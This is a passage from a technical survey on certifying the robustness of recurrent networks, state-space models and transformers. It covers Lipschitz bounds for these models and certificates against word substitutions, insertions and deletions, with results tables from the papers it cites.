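Their toy unit updates its state by

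h_t = relu(h_{t−1} + x_t), with h₀ = 0.

Suppose no input exceeds 0.1, and consider the invariant h_t ≤ a·t. It holds at the start, because both sides are zero. If it holds at step t − 1, then h_t is at most a(t − 1) + 0.1, which is no more than a·t whenever a is at least 0.1. This argument involves a single step, with t left as a variable, so checking it takes the same work for ten steps as for a thousand.

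The value of a must be large enough for the statement to be true, but small enough for the statement to prove that the class stays the same. According to Ryou and colleagues, the method finds suitable values automatically by binary search, but it covers only plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

The invariant must also have a suitable form. The rotating matrix from the previous section multiplies every state's length by 0.849 but interval widths by 1.2. Suppose we try to prove that each coordinate of the deviation from the original state stays within a·t at step t. One step can turn a deviation of a(t − 1) in both coordinates into 1.2a(t − 1) + δ in one of them. From the sixth step on, this exceeds a·t for every a, so the proof fails. But a limit of 9.4δ on the deviation's Euclidean length does carry over from one step to the next, because 0.849 × 9.4δ + 1.414δ is just below 9.4δ. Invariants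 that limit each unit separately can therefore fail for the same reason as intervals.

Analyzing one generic step also discards information about the particular sequence. A text has a different word at each step, but an invariant that treats all steps alike must cover the whole range of inputs at every step. The approach is better suited to properties that should hold for all inputs in a fixed range, such as limits on a controller's output, than to the robustness of one sentence.

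### Network size, sequence length and radius

Ryou and colleagues varied the size of their MNIST networks and certified 100 correctly classified images for each, allowing changes of up to 0.01 in every pixel. The last column gives the time for the full version of Prover.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, basic | Certified, full | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
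| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Widening a layer increased the computation time roughly in proportion but did not lower the certified share. Adding layers reduced that share for the basic version, while the full version compensated, perhaps because more layers give it more weights to adjust. The largest network tested was an LSTM with four layers of 256 units, which recognised six physical activities from motion sensors with 88% accuracy. Verifying it took less time than verifying the much smaller speech networks, because the verifier needs a separate proof for every rival class and there were only five.

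Sequence length had the largest effect. The full version's certified share fell from 91% on the four-step network to 63% on the seven-step one. Both networks read the same 784 pixels, so the attacker can change equally many numbers in each. They differ only in how the pixels are divided into steps and in their trained weights.

DeepPrism with sixteen rectangles shows the same pattern over a range of radii. Both networks here have one layer of 32 units.

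| Change allowed in every pixel | Certified, 4 steps | Certified, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.008 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.011 | 89% | 71% |
| 0.014 | 72% | 32% |
| 0.017 | 38% | 10% |
| 0.020 | 23% | 3% |

At small radii, the two networks are equally easy to certify. Beyond about 0.01, the certified share falls quickly, and it falls sooner for the longer sequence. Neither Ryou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues attacked the uncertified images, so some of them may be fragile. But dividing the rectangles more finely raised the certified share on the two-layer network from 20% to 64% without changing the network, so at least 44 of the 100 images were robust but could not be certified with the coarser division.

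The radii are also small compared with those for feed-forward networks. Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, about 20 times the largest change at which most digits in the table are still certified. But they trained their network on interval bounds, whereas Ryou and colleagues trained the LSTM in their POPQORN comparison in the ordinary way. Much of the difference may therefore come from training, which would agree with the large gains Du and colleagues found when training recurrent networks on interval bounds.

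## Can recurrent networks, state-space models and attention be given a Lipschitz bound?

Verifiers for gated networks follow each input through every step, and their bounds loosen as the sequence gets longer. A Lipschitz bound is calculated once for the whole classifier, and the margin at any input then gives a certified radius. In a recurrent classifier, the bound depends mainly on how much each state update enlarges or shrinks existing differences between hidden states. Updates that shrink these differences give small bounds, but they also erase information about earlier inputs.

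### How a change reaches the final state

Take the recurrence h_t = φ(A h_{t−1} + B x_t), where φ has a slope between 0 and 1, as relu and tanh do. Let a and b be the spectral norms of A and B. Run the network on two sequences whose inputs differ by d_t at step t, and let e_t be the difference between the two states. Since φ never enlarges a difference,

‖e_t‖ ≤ a‖e_{t−1}‖ + b‖d_t‖.

Both runs start from the same state, so repeated substitution gives

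‖e_T‖ ≤ b(‖d_T‖ + a‖d_{T−1}‖ + a²‖d_{T−2}‖ + ⋯ + a^(T−1)‖d₁‖).

A change made k steps before the end is therefore multiplied by at most a^k·b by the time it reaches the final state. If the input at every step can change by up to r, the final state can change by at most br(1 + a + ⋯ + a^(T−1)). If r instead limits the Euclidean norm of the change across the whole sequence, the bound is br√(1 + a² + ⋯ + a^(2(T−1))). The table gives both bounds for 64 steps and b = 1.

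| a | Factor for an input 63 steps back | Whole change limited to r | Every step can change by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0013 | 2.3r | 10r |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 6.0r | 47r |
| 1 | 1 | 8r | 64r |
| 1.1 | 405 | 973r | 4,448r |

For a below 1, the last two columns never exceed r/√(1 − a²) and r/(1 − a), however long the sequence is. For a = 1, they grow as √T and T, and for a above 1 they grow exponentially in T. A two-class score s = C h_T changes by at most ‖C‖ times these amounts.

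### The price in memory

With a = 0.9, an input 63 steps back keeps at most 0.13% of its influence. This limits the certified radius when an early input determines the answer. Suppose two 64-step sequences belong to different classes but differ only at the first step, by a distance D. Their scores have opposite signs and differ by at most ‖C‖·b·a^63·D, so at least one score is at most half that amount from zero. Dividing the size of that score by ‖C‖·b gives the sequence's certified radius against a change at the last step, which is at most a^63·D/2. This is 0.066% of D for a = 0.9 and D/2 for a = 1.

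An orthogonal matrix A keeps its norm a at exactly 1. Miller and Hardt (2018) report in *Stable Recurrent Models* that an earlier study found this constraint lowered performance on several tasks, and instead let the norm vary slightly around 1. Over 64 steps, a norm of 1.01 could still enlarge a change at the first step by a factor of 1.87.

### How much accuracy does stability cost?

Miller and Hardt call a recurrent network stable if its update is a contraction with some factor λ < 1 for every input and every pair of states. They prove that such a network forgets. Suppose no input is longer than M, and the update enlarges input differences by at most a factor of L. A copy of the network that reads only the last k inputs then ends within ε of the full network's state, provided that

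k ≥ log(LM / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

With λ = 0.9, LM = 1 and ε = 0.01, 66 inputs are enough, so a feed-forward network that reads a window of 66 inputs could replace the recurrent one.

To measure how much a stability constraint reduces accuracy, Miller and Hardt first trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs without it. They then retrained the best ones with the constraint, using the same settings. In the plain networks, they enforced it by reducing the singular values of A to below 1 after every gradient step.

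| Task and measure | Plain, free | Plain, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting the next character, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

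The constraint removes the LSTM's entire advantage over the plain network in character prediction and about a third of it in word prediction, though Miller and Hardt describe the gap between the constrained and unconstrained LSTMs as small.

The LSTM conditions are very restrictive. Let f be the highest value any forget gate can reach. In each row of the weights from the hidden state, the absolute values must sum to less than 1 − f for the input and output gates, at most (1 − f)/4 for the new content, and less than (1 − f)² for the forget gate. If a cell can retain 90% of its content (f = 0.9), these limits are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01, which allow almost no feedback from the hidden state. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker set might reduce accuracy less.

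Miller and Hardt argue that the gap is illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs are already stable on real data. They used gradient ascent to look for hidden states whose difference persisted. On sequences from the data, the differences shrank over about 80 steps in the character model and 100 in the word model. This suggests that the effect of earlier hidden states fades in trained LSTMs, but it can't support a certificate. The search may miss the worst pair of states, an attacker can use sequences outside the data, and a difference that is smaller after 80 steps may have grown first.

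The plain networks also don't show that strong contraction leaves performance intact. Their singular values could stay just below 1, so an input 63 steps back may keep nearly all its influence. The tasks also may not need long memory. Miller and Hardt point out that if stable and unstable models do equally well, either the task does not require long memory or the unstable model lacks it.

### "Lipschitz" networks without certificates

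Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a task that does need long memory, in which the network reads an MNIST digit one pixel at a time over 784 steps. Their network reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for an LSTM. Its name seems to promise a certificate, but "Lipschitz" refers to the activation function, tanh. The state follows the differential equation

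dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b),

which the computer solves approximately in discrete steps.

Erichson and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the state returns to an equilibrium exponentially fast. In one version, all eigenvalues of (A + Aᵀ)/2 are negative, and the smallest of their absolute values, μ, exceeds ‖W‖. They acknowledge that the weights may leave this stable region during training. They tested robustness against noise and attacks but computed no certified radii. Under one attack, their network's accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 88.5% for a simpler network of the same type.

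If the trained weights satisfy the condition, a Lipschitz bound follows. The matrix A shrinks the difference between two runs at a rate of at least μ, while W and the changed input enlarge it. The difference therefore never exceeds ‖U‖/(μ − ‖W‖) times the largest input change. This bound holds for the differential equation, and the discrete version needs its own calculation. The conflict with memory also remains, because longer memory requires a smaller guaranteed rate of forgetting, μ − ‖W‖, which makes the bound larger.

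### Bounding the gain over a whole sequence

A difference can fade over many steps even if some updates increase its Euclidean length. The matrix [[0.5, 0.8], [0, 0.5]], which failed the row-sum test for intervals, has a spectral norm of 1.04, so the bound above grows without limit. But if we measure length as √(h₁² + 4h₂²), each step multiplies it by at most 0.74. This weighted length is between one and two times the Euclidean length, so after t steps the Euclidean length of the difference is at most 2 × 0.74^t times its original value. Any positive definite matrix P defines a weighted length of this kind, √(hᵀPh).

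Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build networks that are guaranteed to contract in such a length. At each step, a linear recurrence exchanges values with a layer of nonlinear units, whose outputs w satisfy

w = φ(Dw + terms from the state and the input).

Since w appears on both sides, the network has to solve for w at each step. If D's only nonzero entries are below its diagonal, the network can compute the units one after another, as in an ordinary deep network.

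These networks can also have a prescribed gain γ. For two runs with state difference e_t, input difference d_t and output difference g_t, define V_t = e_tᵀPe_t. The design ensures that

V_{t+1} − V_t ≤ γ‖d_t‖² − ‖g_t‖²/γ.

V starts at zero and is never negative, so adding up all steps gives

Σ‖g_t‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖d_t‖².

V may rise at individual steps, as long as the input change accounts for the rise. For the nonlinear units, Revay and colleagues use LipSDP's inequality between input and output changes. The guarantee then holds if a certain matrix is positive definite. They build this matrix as XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive number, and calculate the network's weights from its blocks. Every X gives a network with the guarantee, so training can adjust X freely.

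When a two-class score s is read from the last output, the certified radius for the total change to the input sequence is |s|/γ, whatever the sequence's length. This radius can be conservative because γ bounds the change in all the outputs together. For h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + x_t, the gain over all outputs is 10, but the final state alone changes by at most 2.3 times the total input change.

A network can have a limited gain and still have a long memory. For example, it can store its last 63 inputs, shift them by one place at each step, and output the input from 63 steps earlier unchanged. Its gain is then 1, but its state must be large enough to hold 63 inputs.

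Keeping an answer available for many steps is harder. Suppose two sequences differ by D at one step, and their scores must then have opposite signs and absolute values of at least m for 64 steps. The squared output differences sum to at least 64 × 4m² and at most γ²D², so the radius m/γ is at most D/16. This limit falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, whereas the limit for a = 0.9 falls exponentially.

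State-space models can have the same kind of guarantee. In *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025), each layer applies a linear recurrence with gain at most γ, then a function with Lipschitz constant at most ζ, and adds the layer's input to the result. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 + ζγ, and multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole stack. Six layers with ζγ = 1/6 have a combined constant of at most (7/6)⁶, or about 2.5, not counting the linear maps at the two ends.

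Massai and colleagues define gain by comparing the size of the output with the size of the input, but a certificate needs a bound on how much the output changes when the input changes. For example, x·sin(x²) is never larger than x in absolute value, but its slope is unbounded. In L2RU, the same number also bounds output differences, because a linear recurrence responds to the difference between two inputs as it would to any other input, and the functions between the recurrences are Lipschitz.

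Training starts with the eigenvalues of A close to 1 to preserve long memory. If the gain is fixed, units that fade slowly must then have a weak effect on the output. A single unit with decay factor λ and gain 1 passes on at most (1 − λ)λ^63 of an input from 63 steps earlier, which is 0.013% for λ = 0.9 and no more than 0.6% for any λ. A combination of many units can pass on more, as the network of stored inputs shows.

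Massai and colleagues tested L2RU on modelling a physical system from measurements. Revay and colleagues tested their networks on the same kind of task, and also on state estimation and control. Neither paper reports certified accuracy for a sequence classifier.

### Why ordinary attention has no finite constant

Transformers use attention instead of a recurrent state. Attention computes the output at each position as a weighted average over all positions. If each position holds a single number x_i, the output at position i is Σ_j p_ij x_j, where the weights p_ij are proportional to exp(c·x_i·x_j) and add up to 1 over j. The constant c is learned in training.

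Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. When x_i = 0, all N weights equal 1/N, so the output is the mean of the inputs. Its slope with respect to x_i is then

c × (variance of the inputs) + 1/N,

which has no upper limit.

For example, with c = 1 and inputs 0, 100 and −100, the output at the first position is 0. If the first input changes to 0.01, the weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the output jumps to 57.5.

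Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that on any closed, bounded region this constant grows at most in proportion to √n for sequences of length n. Transformers usually keep the inputs bounded with layer normalisation, which divides each token's vector by the spread of its entries. But Brau and colleagues point out that this step becomes arbitrarily sensitive as the spread approaches zero.

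Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance, so in one dimension the attention weights are proportional to exp(−c(x_i − x_j)²). This gives the two distant inputs in the example almost no weight, so the output moves only from 0 to about 0.01. In more dimensions, the guarantee also requires multiplying both tokens in each comparison by the same weight matrix.

The constant still depends on the sequence length. With c = 1, a token gives another token at distance d only exp(−d²) times the weight it gives itself, so a single distant token matters little. But N tokens at that distance can together match the weight it gives itself when d² is about log N. The variance, and therefore the slope, can then be of order log N. Kim and colleagues prove upper bounds that grow roughly as log N in ℓ∞ distance and √N·log N in ℓ2 distance. The length-dependent factor in the ℓ2 bound is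 about 82 for 64 tokens and 600 for 1,024. To keep the constant at 1, a designer would have to scale down the attention output accordingly.

### Transformers trained with a known constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the dot product but limit the size of its inputs. They measure a vector's size by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, where d is the number of entries. If every vector entering attention has an RMS of at most 1, dividing the dot products by d instead of the usual √d keeps attention's Lipschitz constant small.

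They also changed how the network adds each layer's result to its input. An ordinary transformer computes x + block(x), which can double the constant at every layer even if the block's own constant is 1. In a network with N layers, they used

(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x),

which keeps the constant at 1 in that case. They removed layer normalisation and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

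The table gives the share of tokens in internet text that transformers with 145 million parameters predicted correctly. LipsFormer is an earlier design that replaces the parts of a transformer with Lipschitz versions.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
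| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model needed four times as much training text as the ordinary transformer. With a cap above 1, vectors can grow from layer to layer, which raises the bound for attention, and the layers' bounds multiply. The resulting bound is probably very loose. In a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But a certificate has to use the proven bound of 10^264, and dividing any realistic margin by that number leaves a radius of practically zero.

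Even the bound of 10 would certify little, because it limits the RMS change over all the logits, and that change could be concentrated in two of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, an RMS change of 10δ could then reduce the margin by about 3,200δ. A margin of 5 would certify the prediction only against embedding changes with an RMS below 0.0016, while the embeddings have an RMS of up to 1.

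A small Lipschitz constant reduces performance less on a simpler task. A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that Newhouse and colleagues say may not have been tuned carefully. They tested robustness only on small CIFAR-10 networks without attention. Two of these had the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound withstood attacks better.

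### Has anyone certified a transformer at useful radii?

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

Several papers claim certificates for transformers that classify images. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues) bounds the sensitivity of ordinary attention near a given input and reports "non-vacuous" certified robustness. *CertViT* starts from a pretrained transformer and alternates between lowering its Lipschitz bound and restoring its accuracy. These results show certification is possible, but they do not refute Brau and colleagues, because a non-vacuous certified radius can still be much smaller than a convolutional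 network's.

Other designs avoid attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) certifies a version of ShiftViT, an image model that replaces attention with shifts. Hu and colleagues also chose shifts for LipNeXt, because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". LipNeXt's results therefore do not show that Lipschitz certification works for attention.

For language, *WARP* (2026) gives a Lipschitz certificate for a repaired transformer, but only around a vector inside the network. Its constant covers two weight matrices and an activation function after that vector. Changing a word affects the vector through the earlier attention layers and may move it much further than the certified radius. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* instead computes bounds through the attention layers for each input, so it needs no global Lipschitz constant.

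## How can a guarantee cover changed, added or deleted words?

The certificates described so far cover small changes to numerical values, such as pixels, sound samples or word embeddings. Someone attacking a text classifier instead replaces, adds or deletes words. A guarantee for such edits can come from intervals that enclose the allowed words, from a vote over randomly altered texts, or from a limit on how much one edit can change the classifier's score.

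### Why distance between embeddings fits text poorly

As with Thapliyal's classifier, an ℓ∞ ball large enough to cover one replaced word also allows the same change at every position. In a text of 100 words, each represented by 32 numbers, all 3,200 numbers can change by the ball's full radius at once. An ℓ2 ball allows less unnecessary change, but one that reaches a synonym at distance D also lets all 100 words move by D/10 at once.

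Added words cause a worse problem because ℓp distance is undefined between sequences of different lengths. Inserting a word at the start of a 100-word text moves every other word one place along and gives 101 vectors instead of 100, so the two texts have no difference vector to measure. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that even at equal length, an ℓp neighbourhood excludes sequences that are only slightly misaligned.

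Edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turn one sequence into another, avoids both problems. Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, while Hamming distance allows only substitutions. The edited unit may be a character, a word or a byte, so two radii are comparable only if they are measured in the same unit.

The number of edited texts is finite but usually too large to try them all. If each of 100 words has five substitutes, there are 6^100 versions, or about 10^78. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports the number of versions for film reviews from IMDB, a standard collection for sentiment classification. The median was 10^31 and the maximum was 10^271.

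Linear recurrences are an exception for substitutions. Their score is a sum with one term per word, so the worst text has the worst substitute at each position, and computing 600 terms is enough to find the worst of all 10^78 versions. If only two words can change, the exact minimum comes from replacing the two words whose worst substitutes lower the score most. Thapliyal's toxic-comment classifier could therefore have exact certificates for synonyms without using embedding distances. This method doesn't work for a network with activation functions, because the effect of one word then depends on the others.

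### A box around the allowed substitutes

Jia and colleagues gave each word up to eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours among word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart. They then used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence implausible. The attacker could replace every word at once.

For each position, the method takes the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate over the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of all those words, and interval bound propagation uses the box to compute bounds through each layer of the network. LSTM gates also require multiplying two intervals, and the product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints.

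A box fits a group of word vectors badly if they lie along a diagonal. Jia and colleagues therefore passed each pretrained vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training could arrange the vectors of similar words to fit a box better. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on a two-class task.

Giving all similar words the same embedding can also merge words with opposite meanings, because similarity forms chains. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

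The table shows results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters promising substitutions. It can miss substitutions that would succeed, so its column gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

| Network | Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
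| Convolutional | intervals | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | intervals | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the interval-trained convolutional network, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.8 points to the certified accuracy. Training for the guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so it was underfitting. Computation was a smaller problem. Training took two to four times as long as usual, and certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the attack on them took over three hours.

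The LSTM's lower figures are consistent with interval errors growing over many steps, but training can sometimes prevent that growth. An appendix to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* describes a toy task in which an LSTM reads 3 to 10 words and decides whether the first and last are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The trained network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 tests, presumably by closing its gates to the middle words, though these sequences are much shorter than a film review.

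Boxes at the input cannot represent a limit on the number of edits. If an attacker may replace any one character with any other, every position needs a box containing the whole alphabet, and together these boxes contain every text of that length. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, also in 2019, placed the box later in a convolutional network, after the network had combined all positions into one vector. This requires running the network up to that point on every text that one edit can produce.

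For typing errors on neighbouring keys, each news item had at most 722 such texts. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) extended the method to any insertion, deletion or replacement of one character. This raised the maximum to 85,686 texts, and the method took about as long as checking the answer on every text directly.

### Keeping count of the edits

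Texts that begin with the same words share the same early states in an LSTM, so a guarantee can cover many edits without listing every edited text. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses this in its method, ARC, to certify robustness to edits that a user defines as a small program. The language for these programs comes from the same team's *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each rule in a program specifies which words it matches, what may replace them and how often it may apply. For example, one rule might delete up to two words such as "the" or "to", and another might replace up to two words with synonyms.

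Consider a single rule that deletes words. Let H(j, u) be a box containing every state the LSTM can reach after the first j words of the original text, with exactly u deletions so far. If word j stays, the LSTM reads it from a state in H(j−1, u). If word j disappears, the state remains in H(j−1, u−1). So

H(j, u) = smallest box containing LSTM(x_j, H(j−1, u)) and H(j−1, u−1).

For a substitution, the LSTM instead starts from H(j−1, u−1) and reads a box of substitutes. For a duplicated word, it reads the word twice. Two rules that can each apply up to twice give nine combinations of counts, so ARC stores nine boxes per word. The work therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, although the number of edited texts grows much faster. Each merge loses accuracy. If a unit lies in [1, 2] for one group of texts and in [10, 12] for another, the merged box must cover [1, 12].

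Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The allowed sets were small enough to check exhaustively, so the last column is the exact robust accuracy.

| Allowed edits | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deletions, 2 synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| 2 deletions, 2 synonyms | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
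| 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Training with ARC raised true robustness by about nine points and the share of sentences that could be certified by 55 to 68 points, so it mostly made existing robustness provable. When up to five words could be duplicated and five replaced with synonyms, a sentence could have up to about 10^10 variants, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average.

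Training a network to withstand a limited number of edits also lowers its accuracy less than training it to withstand edits everywhere. On IMDB, an LSTM that reads in both directions, trained to withstand one synonym substitution, had 87.7% standard accuracy and 77.8% certified accuracy. The same kind of network trained with Jia and colleagues' method, which allows any number of substitutions, had 76.8% standard accuracy and 67.0% certified accuracy when ARC certified it against one substitution.

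With three synonyms allowed, POPQORN's linear bounds, described earlier for LSTMs, certified 28% of examples on a network with ordinary training, compared with 5% for ARC. On a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC 67%. The comparison is biased towards ARC, because POPQORN needed a ball large enough to cover each word's synonyms, and it crashed on 45% of the examples for the ARC-trained network. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

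### Transformers and replaced words

Attention multiplies two uncertain vectors and then normalises the results, so bounds need special rules for both operations. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules and certified a small attention model on 72.4% of sentence pairs, allowing word substitutions in one sentence of each pair. Shi and co-workers (2020) carried linear bounds through the attention layers of transformers. DeepT, by Bonaert and co-workers (2021), used zonotopes instead, as Cert-RNN does for recurrent networks. Both transformer methods cover replaced words but not added or deleted ones, because they need a fixed number of positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scaling verification to production models remains a challenge. For larger pretrained transformers such as RoBERTa, recent certificates against word edits come from smoothing.

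### Votes that hide the edits

Randomized smoothing for text randomly changes the words instead of adding Gaussian noise. SAFER, by Ye and co-workers (2020), replaces each word with a random word from a list of similar ones. RanMASK, by Zeng and co-workers (2021), hides a fixed share of the words behind a mask symbol. RS-Del deletes elements at random.

One argument explains all three: the random change may erase the difference between the original text and the attacked one. Suppose we can draw their altered copies together so that they are identical with probability at least h. The base classifier gives the same answer on identical copies, so no class's share of the vote can differ by more than 1 − h. If the winning class has share μ, it keeps its majority as long as

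μ − (1 − h) > 1/2.

For SAFER, h depends on how much the word lists overlap. If two similar words have lists of 100 words and share 90, random choices from the two lists can agree with probability 0.9. After r such substitutions, h is 0.9^r. A 75% vote is then guaranteed to remain a majority after two substitutions, with at least 56%, but not after three. For RanMASK, a changed word can affect the vote only if it is left unmasked. When 90% of the words are masked, h is again close to 0.9^r in a long text, but the attacker may use any replacement word.

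Zhang and colleagues tested SAFER and ARC on IMDB reviews with up to two words replaced by synonyms. SAFER certified 86.7% of the reviews and ARC 79.6%. SAFER needed thousands of random copies of each review and allowed a 1% chance of error, whereas ARC's certificate is certain.

Smoothing by random deletion can handle added or deleted words, even though it never adds or replaces anything itself. Masking cannot, because the masked copies keep the length of the text. Suppose the smoothing deletes each element with probability p, and an attacker substitutes r elements. If the same deletions are applied to the original and altered sequences, the resulting copies are identical when all r changed elements are deleted, which happens with probability h = p^r.

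If the attacker adds r elements, all of them disappear with probability p^r, and what remains has the same distribution as a copy of the original. The winning share is therefore at least p^r·μ. If the attacker deletes r elements, exchange the roles of the two sequences. With probability p^r, smoothing the original removes those same elements, which gives μ ≤ p^r·μ′ + (1 − p^r), where μ′ is the share after the attack. These inequalities give three limits on r for a two-class majority vote:

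- substitutions, or any mixture of edits: log(3/2 − μ) / log p
- insertions only: log(1/(2μ)) / log p
- deletions only: log(2(1 − μ)) / log p

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the vote withstands 5 edits of any kind, 6 if all are insertions, or 21 if all are deletions. It tolerates deletions best because the smoothing itself already deletes words.

Unlike Gaussian smoothing, this method has a maximum radius that more samples cannot raise. The maximum is log(1/2)/log p, reached when the vote is certain (μ = 1).

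| Share deleted | Largest possible radius | Words left of 230 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 23 |
| 95% | 13 | about 12 |
| 99% | 68 | about 2 |
| 99.5% | 138 | about 1 |

Large radii suit long sequences with a lot of repetition. In a malware test, RS-Del certified 91% of programs against changes to any 128 bytes. It used about a thousand copies of each file, while brute force would need more than 10^308 copies. With an ordinary majority vote, that radius requires deleting at least 99.46% of the bytes from each copy. A program can still have thousands of bytes left, but a film review would have one or two words.

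The user can also count edits in machine instructions instead of bytes. Changing the voting threshold can make the guarantee stronger for malicious files than for harmless ones, which is useful because attackers seldom want a harmless file flagged.

Text-CRS, by Zhang and co-workers (2024), tries to cover substitutions, reorderings, insertions and deletions by shuffling word positions and adding noise to embeddings. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) object that its certificates hold in embedding space and typically fail to cover any number of actual edits. They propose a competing method, but their objection fits the earlier problem with embeddings, that a certificate for a small ℓ2 change covers a new word only if that word's vector lies within the radius.

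### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate leaves too few words in a short text and more than necessary in a long one. AdaptDel keeps roughly the same number of words, k, whatever the text's length. For a text of n words, it sets the deletion rate to 1 − k/n, but never below a chosen minimum. For IMDB, the minimum is 90% and k is 23. A 460-word review therefore has a deletion rate of 95% instead of 90%, which raises the largest possible radius for substitutions from 6 to 13.

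The simple proof no longer covers insertions and deletions, because they change the length and therefore the deletion rate. They multiply the probability of a copy that keeps i words by a factor that rises or falls steadily with i. The worst base classifier gives the correct answer on the copies whose probability falls most. This is the half-space argument for Gaussian noise, with the number of words kept in place of distance. The bound depends only on the number of edits of each type, so a computer can quickly check every combination of these numbers.

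The tests used RoBERTa as the base classifier. Each certificate used 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to estimate that class's share, with a 5% chance of error. CERT-ED applies RS-Del's fixed deletion rate to text. AdaptDel+ also tunes the number of surviving words for each range of lengths. Each cell gives standard accuracy, followed by the mean certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

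| Data | RanMASK, 90% | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 57.2% / 0.61 | 58.6% / 0.75 | 57.0% / 0.99 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 86.9% / 2.33 | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| Spam e-mails | 97.7% / 5.09 | 97.8% / 5.03 | 97.7% / 6.25 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 97.9% / 4.83 | 98.2% / 4.94 | 97.9% / 5.65 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

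The published table mislabels the IMDB and spam results, so the labels here come from a second table that repeats the AdaptDel figures. RanMASK's radii cover only substitutions.

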